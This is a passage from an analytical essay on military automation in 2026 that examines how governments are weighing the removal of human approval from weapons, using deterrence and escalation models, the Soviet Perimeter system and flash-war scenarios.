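Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, sent Hegseth six questions about the revision a week after Trump ordered it. Gallego (2026) fears that weapons fielded in a hurry could kill American troops, or civilians in countries that host American bases. Host governments might then close the bases, which would give an enemy a reason to trick the software into causing such an accident. If he is right, automating quickly could give a rival an opportunity.

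Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that any policy must take account of what adversaries are doing, because the United States will have to respond to it. Rounds and Gallego may agree about the danger from rivals, but Gallego worries that a rival will exploit a badly tested weapon, while Rounds worries that a rival will field a better one.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that, as Liang describes it, would write into law a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive. The committee added that people would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene or shut it down. The military would have to record how the weapon selected targets and keep a file of failures and near misses. The bill would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

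These rules would make it harder to take people out of the loop altogether, but they would not preserve human approval. A stop button might satisfy them even if the officer had only five seconds to use it, as in the example of the ship and the missile. Liang notes that the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them and of military AI. In its budget proposal, the Pentagon sought a two-thirds cut to the office that would check whether the weapons work in realistic conditions. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon's discretion. The Senate bill had not yet reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it that summer.

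### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for Autonomous Warfare Command. The headquarters, led by a four-star officer, would speed up the armed forces' adoption of drones and robots. The United States has 11 combatant commands, and according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), the last new one was Space Command in 2019.

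Hegseth's main example was Ukraine. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes him as saying that Ukraine's lesson was that a military needs a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars. He named the preparatory project after the Battle of Agincourt, where an outnumbered English army with longbows beat French knights in expensive armour. He also said that the pace of war was changing faster than "the process to support it". From the context, he seems to have meant the process of buying and fielding weapons, which takes years and can be made faster while people still approve attacks.

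Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Pentagon asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them as part of an attempt to triple its spending on autonomous warfare. The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026) reports that the request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator's work, rose from $226 million to $54.6 billion, or about 240 times as much. If $74 billion is triple the earlier total, the total grew by about $49 billion, which is less than the group's own increase of about $54 billion. If the two reports count the same things, some of the group's money must therefore have come from other parts of the drone budget.

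*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable that the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, issued on 30 November. They set deadlines of 4 December for sending instructions to the armed forces, 31 December for discussing new powers with Congress and 7 January 2027 for proposing a commander. The command is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) explains that the president can create the command under existing law but may need Congress to grant its budget and purchasing powers. West and Strasiser wrote that, if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

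The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of affordable unmanned systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which roughly means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The mission includes nothing about who approves an attack.

However, buying many more drones could weaken human approval without anyone deciding to remove it. In the earlier example, ten pilots who each needed two minutes to choose a target could send 300 drones an hour. If the command gave them 3,000 an hour, they would have twelve seconds for each. The way the Pentagon chooses drones could have a similar effect. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* covers a letter in which West and Strasiser promised that competitions, exercises and combat performance would decide which systems the military buys in quantity. A drone that does not wait for a person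 may do better in such a competition, unless the judges also count attacks on the wrong targets against it.

Hegseth also asked Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich to lead Project Meridian, a study of future warfare that is due in January 2027. Luckey founded Anduril, which sells autonomous weapons, so his company could profit if the study found that the United States needed more of them, though that wouldn't make the finding wrong. Support for automation extends beyond Hegseth and his advisers. The Senate committee recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems in June, more than three months before his speech.

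### Britain

British officials have come closest to saying that they might remove human approval because their rivals will. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times report, says defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One said "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Βρετανία* (2026), a Greek account of the same report, names Al Carns, the armed forces minister, who said it must be possible to take the human out of the loop when necessary because adversaries will not accept the same limits.

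This is a prediction about what adversaries would do, and neither account reports Carns or the other officials identifying a weapon that already does it. In the stag hunt, these officials have a low *q*, meaning they do not expect the other side to keep requiring approval, so they want to be able to drop the requirement too.

Carns also insisted that his position did not conflict with government policy, and he was probably right. The policy, published in 2022, does not require humans to choose every target. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* quotes the Ministry of Defence as requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean choosing each target or, in some contexts, setting limits beforehand. Carns pointed out that some British missile systems can already find and attack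 targets with little human intervention. Britain might therefore be able to remove human approval in some cases without changing its policy. The ministry says it has no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon, but what that rules out depends heavily on what it means by "fully".

Britain is spending money on faster military decisions. In January 2026 the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that would develop software for Asgard, a programme for finding and striking targets more quickly. The contracts focus on the "decide" stage, and the ministry says the software will support the people who make decisions. It links Asgard to a promise in the 2025 defence review to make the armed forces ten times as lethal within a decade.

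A change of government does not seem to have slowed any of this. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) said in October that the new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for AI. In November, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticised the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Overton works for a campaign group, but his criticism matters even to people who favour automation. Whether to drop a check depends on how many more mistakes the weapons would make without it, and the ministry will struggle to find that out if it does not count the civilians it harms.

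### China and Russia

Chinese strategists expect war to become "intelligentized", meaning that AI will change it as thoroughly as computer networks did. The Chinese government described this kind of war as "on the horizon" in its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*. It also accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority and warned that China risked falling behind technologically. In 2022, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that China would speed up developing unmanned, intelligent combat forces. These statements fit quite well with a military technology race in which China is trying to catch up with the United States. But neither the white paper's remarks on intelligent war nor Xi's pledge is a decision to let weapons fire without human approval.

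At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed uncrewed aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and ground robots. But a parade reveals little about how a machine's software will behave in battle, as Robert Work pointed out about Russian tanks. Officially, China favours human control. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's position on conventional weapons is less restrictive, since the definition of autonomous weapons it proposed at the Geneva talks covers only those that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started.

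Russia also says it accepts human control, but argues in Geneva that each state should decide what form it takes. In his best-known remark on the subject, Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but he was talking about AI in general. The war in Ukraine has probably influenced Russian forces more. In 2025 Russia began to set up a separate branch for unmanned systems, about a year after Ukraine did.

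Russia may already have weapons that choose their own targets. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, it reportedly uses Lancet drones with an advanced ability to find targets by themselves, but it is unclear how much a person is involved in the final decision. The same article gives a clearer example from Ukraine, which the United States and Britain have helped to arm. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can recognise and attack preset categories of military target, so it appears to count as autonomous under the American definition. Semafor also notes that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off the operator.

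### Rivals, Ukraine and politics at home

The table compares the reasons that governments gave with what they did about human approval.

| Decision or statement | Reason given | Effect on human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator, 2023 | The size of China's forces | None |
| "Any lawful use" order, January 2026 | Faster adoption of AI, which Hegseth calls a race | Removes limits that suppliers set |
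| American targeting doctrine, April 2026 | The speed of future war and unnamed adversaries' AI | Raises the possibility of removing it later |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Unnamed competitors, bureaucracy and control over suppliers | Orders a new directive, which had not appeared by early December |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, September 2026 | Ukraine's example and the price of weapons | None directly, though more drones may leave less time for each decision |
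| British officials' remarks, May 2026 | Unnamed adversaries who will not accept limits | Suggests exceptions under the existing policy |
| Chinese white paper, 2019 | American pursuit of military superiority | None announced |
| Russian unmanned systems branch, 2025 | Mainly the war in Ukraine | None announced |

Governments seem to be funding military automation in response to the size of China's forces and the experience of the war in Ukraine. In the Richardson model, both reasons belong mostly under *g*, the level of automation a side would choose if its rival automated nothing.

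Fear of a faster or less restrained rival appears mainly when officials discuss human approval itself, as in the targeting doctrine and the British remarks. This fear, the *k* in the model, has entered an official American document, but it has mostly led to statements about what a military might have to do. None of these governments has publicly announced that it will stop requiring human approval for a kind of attack that previously required it, although secret changes are possible.

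It is also hard to tell how sincere the fear is. A government that would rather have both sides keep human approval has good reason to offer to keep it as long as its rival does. Trump made no such offer in NSPM-11, and neither account of the British debate mentions one. Officials may have thought that nobody could verify a rival's promise. They may also have wanted the freedom to automate regardless of what the rival did, for domestic reasons such as impatience with procurement rules or a wish to stop suppliers from setting conditions. Either explanation fits what they said. If the second is even partly true, proof that China and Russia keep human approval would slow automation less than the race model predicts.

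## The case for matching a rival's automation as a deterrent

Officials who say they may have to remove human approval usually say a rival would force them to. A more hopeful view is that if both sides automate equally, neither will dare to attack, and the race will end in a standoff instead of a war.

In a February 2026 interview, Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril, compared the build-up of AI weapons to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, a New York Times article by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian, reports him as saying that Russia, China and the United States are all building AI weapons as a deterrent. The article quotes only the phrase "mutually assured destruction" and does not report him claiming that the balance would be stable. Its original headline,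 which also appears in CSET's *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026), emphasizes the comparison more than Luckey did.

In his TED talk *The AI arsenal that could stop World War III*, Luckey contends that building AI weapons at scale may be the surest way to keep the peace. According to Business Insider, he told the Financial Times that autonomy lets a country show its adversaries weapons that cost little and don't require it to sacrifice human lives. Both arguments could also apply to drones that wait for a person to approve each attack.

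Matching a rival's automation could deter it in three ways. It could deny the rival a quick win, ensure retaliation even after an attack has killed a country's leaders or cut its communications, and make a threat credible because no one can withdraw it. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

### Denying a quick win

Governments are more likely to start a war that they expect to be short. Suppose an attacker gains 100 from a quick win and loses 150 in a long war. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a quick win is above 60%. If faster decisions give the attacker a 70% chance, it gains 25 on average. If the defender matches its speed and the chance falls to 50%, the attacker loses 25 on average. This is deterrence by denial, and its advantage is that the defender doesn't have to persuade anyone that it would carry out a terrible threat.

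Luckey's main example is Taiwan. In a Hoover Institution interview (2026), the host quoted a scenario from Luckey's TED talk in which China shoots down American fighters "one by one" and Taiwan falls "within weeks". A defender with thousands of cheap autonomous aircraft could keep fighting after losing its expensive ones, so China could not count on winning that quickly.

But the American side in this scenario runs out of aircraft, and nothing in it suggests that its officers decide too slowly. The extra drones would help even if a person approved each attack, except where jamming cut the link or missiles arrived too quickly for anyone to respond. Denial is therefore a good reason to match a rival's numbers, but a reason to match its level of automation only in the few kinds of fighting where human approval causes the critical delay. Luckey also has a large commercial stake in the conclusion.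 The Hoover host put Anduril's expected 2026 revenue at about $4.3 billion and its value at around $60 billion.

### Retaliation without leaders

An attacker might also hope to escape retaliation by killing the other side's leaders or cutting them off from their forces. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) expects a capable adversary to attack American satellites and command networks early in a war. He describes a DARPA research programme called CODE, in which a group of drones could find and attack targets with one operator nearby or none. An older weapon, the CAPTOR mine, waits underwater until it detects the sound of an enemy ship and then releases a torpedo. Weapons like these can continue a war when nobody can direct it.

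Automating retaliation could greatly strengthen deterrence. If a strike on the leadership has a 70% chance of preventing retaliation that would do 100 units of damage to the attacker, the attacker expects to lose 30 units. If automated retaliation fails only 5% of the time, the attacker expects to lose 95. An attack that would gain it 50 units makes sense only in the first case.

A country can get much of this benefit while leaving the decision to people. British prime ministers write sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), by the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, explains that in the American system a person had to activate an emergency message before machines delivered the launch order to commanders in the field.

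Spare command posts also help. If an enemy has a 60% chance of disabling any one post, and its attacks succeed or fail independently, its chance of disabling every post is 22% with three posts and 8% with five. Spares won't help if one cyberattack can disable all the posts at once. Still, a government worried about losing its leaders can try several other measures before it lets a machine decide.

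### A threat that no one can withdraw

After a nuclear first strike, retaliation would kill millions of people without bringing back any of the victims. An attacker might therefore bet that the surviving leaders would not retaliate. Thomas Schelling, an economist whose work on bargaining shaped American nuclear strategy, considered a "little black box" that would retaliate automatically. No leader would have to decide whether to carry out a threat that had become pointless, so the enemy would have no reason to doubt it.

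*Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) gives arguments for and against a system that launches nuclear weapons automatically. If the owner announces exactly what will trigger the system, the enemy has less to misunderstand and less reason to prolong a crisis to test the owner's nerve. Backing down may also be less humiliating, because giving way to a machine is less of a defeat in a contest of wills. But a false alarm or a hacker could trigger a war that nobody could stop. The system might also work perfectly and still launch in a situation its designers had not imagined. Johnson reports that the nuclear powers currently agree that the risk of an accidental launch outweighs any benefit.

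Leys applies the same idea to conventional weapons. The United States could place autonomous weapons in South Korea and program them to strike North Korean targets once enough North Korean troops had crossed the border. The weapons would have to cut contact with American commanders as soon as they decided to strike, to convince South Korea that Washington would not call them off. As Leys points out, a computer glitch or a large military exercise could trigger the weapons and start a war that might not otherwise have happened.

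This device would partly solve a problem that automation had created. American soldiers in South Korea deter an invasion partly because their deaths would make it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. Destroyed robots would not have the same effect. Leys compares the public outcry when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized an American underwater drone that December. Replacing soldiers with machines would therefore make a border clash less likely to escalate, but would also make America's promise to defend its ally less believable.

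The larger the punishment, the less credible a threat needs to be. If an attack would gain the aggressor 10 and retaliation would cost it 100, any chance of retaliation above 10% makes the attack unattractive. Few attackers could be 90% sure that the survivors of a nuclear strike would do nothing. Johnson also cites research on revenge which suggests that leaders readily commit to retaliation that seems irrational. A nuclear power therefore rarely needs a machine to make its threat credible. If retaliation would cost the aggressor only 15, as it might in a limited conventional war, the chance has to exceed 67%, so an automatic response would add more to deterrence than it would in the nuclear case.

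But governments usually want to end a limited war by negotiation. In another of Leys's scenarios, the United States orders a few autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they meet, then loses the satellites it needs to contact them. Two weeks later the two countries agree to a ceasefire, but the United States cannot notify the submersibles. One of them sinks a Chinese cruiser, American officials admit that they cannot recall the rest, and China breaks off the talks. Leys draws on Schelling's point that a threat works only if the enemy believes it will be spared when it complies. A force of modern submersibles might be strong enough to endanger the peace, unlike the Japanese soldiers who kept fighting on remote islands after 1945.

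It would also be hard to prove that a weapon cannot be recalled. A prudent government would want a secret way to stop it, and its rival would expect this. If the rival therefore treated the threat as a bluff, which it might, the weapon would deter less but could still start a war by mistake.

### When a first strike pays

The three claims are all about discouraging a rival that is thinking of attacking. Crisis stability also depends on whether a government would attack out of fear of being attacked first, and the thresholds for doing so all follow from one formula. Let *P* be the value of peace, *F* of striking first and *S* of being struck first, and let *p* again be the believed chance that the enemy is about to strike. Waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*P* + *pS* on average, so striking first is better when *p* is greater than

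(*P* − *F*) / (*P* − *S*).

Set *P* at 0 and *S* at −100, and let *F* depend on how well the enemy's forces survive. Imagine that each side has 100 launchers, and that each launcher that survives a first strike costs the attacker one point when it fires back:

| Enemy launchers that survive a first strike | Value of striking first (*F*) | Strike if the chance of an attack exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | 10% |
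| 40 | −40 | 40% |
| 80 | −80 | 80% |

In this model, one side can raise the other's threshold only by protecting its own launchers. Suppose both sides have exposed launchers, of which ten would survive. Country A automates its planning so that it can order a strike in five minutes instead of an hour, and country B matches it. Both thresholds stay at 10% because the launchers are as exposed as before. But both governments now have less time to find out whether a warning is false, which makes the crisis more dangerous.

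If B instead spends the money on dispersing its launchers so that 80 would survive, A's threshold rises to 80%, even though B's planning remains slow. B's threshold is still 10%, because it depends on whether A's launchers would survive. B is therefore safer if A's forces are also hard to destroy, which may be difficult to accept for a military that takes pride in being able to find and destroy them.

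A low threshold also makes it easier for one side's fear of attack to give the other a reason to strike. Suppose both thresholds are 10% and A thinks there is a 15% chance that B's fear of an attack has passed 10%. A should then put the chance that B will strike at 15% or more, which is enough for A to strike. With thresholds of 80%, A would have to be 80% sure that B was 80% sure of being attacked. Johnson notes that Schelling called this problem the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

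One complication for the case against matching speed is that a government that falls steadily behind may come to expect so little from peace that war looks better. If *P* drops from 0 to −20 while *F* is −40, the threshold falls from 40% to 25%. Matching could prevent this by reassuring the government that it will not be at its rival's mercy in five years.

Speed can also let forces fire before they are destroyed. If automated launching gets half of the 90 doomed launchers to fire before the enemy's missiles land, the attacker suffers 55 points of damage instead of 10, and its threshold rises from 10% to 55%. This is probably the best argument for automated retaliation. But the launchers would fire on a warning, which could be false. A system with a 1% chance of firing by mistake in each crisis has an 18% chance of doing so at least once in 20 crises. Hidden or well-protected launchers would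 raise the threshold without this risk.

### What the nuclear analogy needs

Automated forces could produce a standoff like the nuclear one only if they could survive an attack and then do unacceptable damage. Each side would need to see what the other had and know who had attacked it. The technology would also have to change slowly enough for both sides to understand the balance.

A large fleet of cheap drones may be hard to destroy in a first strike. If each of 1,000 hidden drones has an independent 10% chance of escaping, about 100 should survive, and almost certainly at least 70. But drones that share software can fail together. Leys reports the philosopher Michal Klincewicz's argument that any program complex enough for a chaotic battlefield will contain flaws that hackers can exploit. If there is a 20% chance that one such flaw lets the enemy disable the whole fleet and prevent any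 retaliation, buying more drones with the same software will not reduce that chance.

Even if 100 drones survived a first strike, they could wreck an airfield but not a country. In the model, *F* might then be −5 instead of −100, and the threshold for a first strike would be very low. Mutually assured destruction depended on retaliation so terrible that almost any first strike would be a disaster for the attacker. Automated conventional weapons would not inflict comparable damage unless they became much more powerful or carried nuclear warheads.

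Automation could also weaken the existing nuclear standoff if it helped a country track its rival's mobile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that it can do this well enough for now. A launcher can keep moving while the attacker relays its position and the missile flies. After half an hour at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was spotted. Underwater drones have small batteries and poor communications, and a country would need a great many sensors to follow submarines even through known bottlenecks. Horowitz warns that these obstacles could shrink if several technologies improve faster than experts expect.

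Outsiders can see a military's machines but not how people control them, which is a problem for deterrence. Even what they can see may not encourage restraint. Frenkel and colleagues report that the drones in Beijing's parade of September 2025 alarmed American officials, who concluded that their own programme was behind and pressed companies to speed up, and Anduril started producing similar drones three months early. Frenkel and colleagues also say it is unclear which country is furthest ahead. Two American officials told them that China and Russia were experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions, but experiments reveal little about what either military would do in a war.

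Uncertainty about how much a rival has automated undermines matching, because a military can then match only its own estimate. Suppose two rivals want only to match each other, and each has automated 30% of its decisions to use force. If each overestimates the other by 10 percentage points every round and matches that estimate, both go to 40%, then 50%, and reach full automation in seven rounds.

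Warning satellites can usually show where a nuclear missile came from, but the source and purpose of an automated attack may be much less clear. Leys imagines a Russian air-defence battery near Syria shooting down a Turkish jet, after which Russia says that its targeting software may have malfunctioned, a claim nobody can check. This could give both governments an excuse to avoid a war, but it could also let an attacker pass off a deliberate shot as a malfunction. Governments might then stop accepting the excuse even when it is true. Johnson cites research showing that leaders tend to think their adversaries are more centralised and better controlled than they are, so a government may assume that a real accident was ordered. Frenkel and colleagues report that countries from Turkey to Pakistan can now develop these weapons, which increases the number of possible attackers. Leys is less worried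 about this because he thinks that, for some time, only the most advanced militaries will build systems good enough to threaten another advanced military.

A nuclear warhead's basic effect on a city has not changed since the 1950s, but the balance between two automated forces could shift with a software update. Leys argues that the outcome when rival systems meet will remain hard to predict, partly because a more adaptable weapon would easily beat a perfectly predictable one. Any lessons from one encounter may also be out of date once both sides have replaced their software. The nuclear balance took time to settle too. In the late 1950s the strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that American bombers might not survive a surprise attack, and submarines later eased much of that worry. Automated forces might eventually find an equivalent to submarines, but it would have to protect them, which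 faster decisions alone do not do.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union came closest to building Schelling's box. Its Perimeter system, often called the "Dead Hand", was meant to guarantee retaliation if a nuclear strike killed the leadership. In most accounts Horowitz has seen, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the Soviet General Staff and wait for a reply. If none came, it would give local commanders the authority to launch and fire communication rockets to transmit orders to attack the United States.

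Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it. Former Soviet officials have given conflicting accounts of how far the last step depended on people. In the version Horowitz describes, Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but kept commanders in the chain. It used no AI in the modern sense, though according to Johnson, some media reports claim that Russia has since added it.

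Perimeter fits the claim about retaliation without leaders quite well, because that was its purpose. But it is a poor example of a machine making a threat credible, because the Soviet Union kept it secret, and an American president could not be deterred by a system he had never heard of. Secrecy made sense if the aim was to protect the system from attack or to reassure Soviet leaders.

The second explanation, which Soviet veterans gave to the American magazine Wired in 2009, is that Perimeter let a leader wait when a warning was ambiguous. He could switch the system on, confident that the Soviet Union would retaliate even if he died, and would no longer have to choose between launching on a possible false alarm and losing the chance to launch at all. If this is right, automated retaliation made a hasty human decision less likely, which is the opposite of what critics usually fear.

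The logic is sound, but there is hardly any evidence that it worked in practice. Stanislav Petrov's false alarm in 1983 is not a test, because Perimeter is thought to have entered service in about 1985. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack, and officers brought President Yeltsin his activated nuclear briefcase. He waited and did not launch. If Perimeter was on duty that day, it had not removed the pressure to consider a quick launch, though it may have made waiting easier. There is no public record of a Soviet or Russian leader holding back because of Perimeter.

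For Perimeter to relieve the pressure, its users also had to trust it not to start a war by mistake. A leader who feared a malfunction would hesitate to switch it on in the kind of confused crisis it was built for.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a similar system for the United States in the online magazine War on the Rocks. They argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving a president less time to respond to an attack, and that an AI system with responses chosen in advance could detect the attack, decide what to do and direct the nuclear forces quickly enough. Their system went further than Perimeter as Horowitz described it, because the machine would also make the decision, although under rules written by people.

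The proposal was poorly received. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly favoured using AI elsewhere in the military, said the following month that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. Luke O'Brien argued in the same magazine that the United States should not build a dead hand. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

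Lowther and McGiffin were right that a president may have very little time. But a short deadline matters most for weapons an enemy could destroy in silos or on runways. The president, or a surviving successor, can hold back missiles on hidden submarines until learning what happened. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former American officials, holds that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States doesn't. The most likely reason is that Russia relies more on land-based missiles and has less reason to trust its submarines to stay hidden.

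AI could also give a president more time without making the decision. If an enemy missile takes thirty minutes to arrive and officers need eight minutes to confirm a launch, software that confirms it in two gives the president six more minutes to think. Horowitz suggests this use but explains that it would be difficult, because there have been almost no real nuclear attacks for software to learn from. Engineers would have to train it on simulated attacks, and an enemy could try to fool it. A false warning would still be less dangerous than a mistaken launch if the president used the extra minutes to question it.

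### Why insecure states are more tempted

Horowitz argues that governments take fewer risks with nuclear AI when they trust their second strike. For example, if a government is already 95% sure it could retaliate, an automatic system can add at most five percentage points of certainty, compared with up to 60 for a government that is only 40% sure. If both think the danger of an accident cancels out ten points of added certainty, the first should refuse the system and the second might accept it.

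Horowitz thinks this may explain why American officials have been wary. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers, said he liked having a "man in the loop" on the new B-21, which the Air Force planned to fly with a crew. Russia, which worries more about losing a conventional war, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and in Poseidon, an uncrewed long-range nuclear torpedo. Horowitz says North Korea and possibly Pakistan might also find automation attractive.

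The examples fit the theory but do not prove it. The United States also has an elected government and stronger conventional forces than Russia, and either difference could explain the caution. Horowitz himself argues that autocrats may turn to machines because they do not trust their soldiers to obey a launch order.

Matching a rival's automation could raise the risk of nuclear war. Suppose the United States matches China partly by building better software for finding Chinese missile launchers. American planners may see this as keeping up, but China would become less confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and more tempted to launch on warning or automate retaliation. Faster conventional war could also raise the risk, because a government that expects to lose its command posts within hours may authorize officers in advance to launch nuclear weapons. Horowitz notes, however,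 that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat, so a faster defeat need not lead to nuclear war.

The danger also changes as people gain experience with a technology. Horowitz describes how users at first trust it more than they should, then trust it too little after accidents and disappointment, and finally come to expect roughly what it can deliver. The danger is greatest when people are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that is still unreliable. Two rivals trying to match each other would be especially likely to do this, because each would see the other's deployment as a sign that the technology worked. Too little trust can also do harm, for example if officers ignore a good system that has correctly identified an alarm as false.

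Horowitz favours a promise by nuclear states to keep people in control of launch decisions. Xi and Biden made a version of it in 2024, and a speaker on a Lawfare podcast said that Trump had not withdrawn from it as far as anyone knew. But Horowitz expects states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack to be less willing to sign, because for them the value of an automatic trigger may outweigh its risk. The promise would therefore be easiest to get from the governments least likely to build such a trigger. Before the others would sign, their rivals might have to stop threatening their submarines and launchers.

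## How two automated forces can escalate by accident

A flash war is a war that machines start before either government has decided anything. The name comes from the "flash crashes" that trading programs have caused in financial markets. Deterrence gives little protection against such a war because it works by influencing what a government decides. No known war has started this way. The concern is based on reasoning about how automated forces would interact, and on accidents and false alarms in which people still made most of the decisions.

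### A glint of sunlight

Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of armed drones close to each other during a severe crisis. An enemy may destroy a swarm that waits, so each side's software has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second. A drone could then fire because its software mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame.

The other side's software now detects a real shot, correctly classifies it as an attack and returns fire, so the first side's remaining drones come under real fire too. Better sensors might have prevented the false reading that started the exchange, but they cannot stop the fighting once it is under way, because every later reading is accurate.

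If each reply takes two seconds, there could be thirty in the first minute, while an officer might need five minutes to learn that anything had happened and a minister might need an hour. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) expect that people will be able to analyse most machine-speed engagements only in hindsight. Officials on each side would see a list of losses and recordings of the enemy firing, but the only record of the glint that started the exchange might be on a sunken drone. Each government would therefore have good evidence that the other had attacked it.

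Keeping a person at each step would not necessarily stop the escalation. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional account of a flash war in which American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. Their story is not evidence, but such an escalation is possible because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds can pass on its mistake almost as quickly as a machine would.

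### Malfunction, misjudgment and pre-emption

*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes inadvertent escalation, which begins with a deliberate act, from accidental escalation, which begins with an act the state did not intend. A technical fault or a state's poor control over its forces could cause accidental escalation.

The shot at the glint is accidental escalation. The reply is inadvertent, because the drone's owners wanted it to return fire but did not want to start a war. If one government then bombs the other's airfields because it expects to be bombed, that is deliberate pre-emption, which depends on how much worse it would be to suffer the first strike than to launch it. A single incident can involve all three kinds of escalation.

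Each cause of escalation needs a different remedy. Testing can reduce malfunctions, but it does little about a weapon that works as designed and does something its designers didn't know a rival would treat as an attack. To prevent that, rivals have to tell each other which actions they would treat that way. Neither measure helps much if a government understands the situation and thinks that waiting would be fatal.

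Altmann and Sauer argue that militaries cannot test the interaction of rival swarms in advance. They are largely right, because a military can test its drones only against its own guess at the enemy's software. The fault could also lie outside the weapons. *Machine Failing* (2024), which examines how software contributes to military accidents, discusses the crash of the American destroyer John S. McCain and the ship's navigation software. It describes an accident at sea as one of the most likely triggers of a conflict between the United States and China.

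### How far a chain would run

A simple model shows how much depends on the readiness of each side's machines to respond. Suppose each automated action triggers *r* further actions on average. The first action leads to *r* more, those lead to *r*², and so on. If *r* is below 1, the expected total, including the first action, is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*).

The expected total is 2 actions when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.9. When *r* is 1 or more, the expected total has no finite limit. If people stop 80% of the triggers, *r* falls from 0.9 to 0.18 and the expected total falls from 10 to 1.2.

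| *r* without intervention | Nobody intervenes | People stop half the triggers | People stop 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | No limit | 4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | No limit | No limit | 2.5 |

People can stop only the triggers they have time to review. If half come too fast for anyone to check, people who stop 80% of the rest stop only 40% overall. At an *r* of 0.9, the expected total is then 2.2, instead of the 1.2 it would be if they could check every trigger.

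The chains would vary widely in length. If triggers occur at random, about 41% of chains at an *r* of 0.9 end with the first action, and 73% end within five actions. A few very long chains bring the average up to 10. Even at an *r* of 1.2, about 69% of chains die out. Years of brief, harmless incidents along a border are therefore weak evidence that the two forces could not set off a long chain.

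Altmann and Sauer accept that the escalation they describe would not occur against an adversary without autonomous weapons, because that adversary could not respond automatically. This is a problem for the idea that matching keeps the peace, since a chain of automatic responses is possible only if the second side automates too.

One side can stop a chain of automated retaliation without the other's cooperation. Suppose each attack by either side triggers an average of 1.5 replies from the other. If one side adds checks that cut its replies to 0.3 per attack, each full round of attack and counterattack multiplies the number of attacks by 1.5 × 0.3, or 0.45, and the chain dies out. That side would have to leave many attacks unanswered for a while, which its commanders might find hard to accept.

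Real forces also face limits that the model leaves out. Two ships with 20 missiles each cannot fire more than 40 between them, whatever *r* is. Distance also leaves some time to telephone the other side, for example when a missile takes ten minutes to arrive. The model fits best where weapons act almost at once, as with jamming, cyberattacks and swarms at close range.

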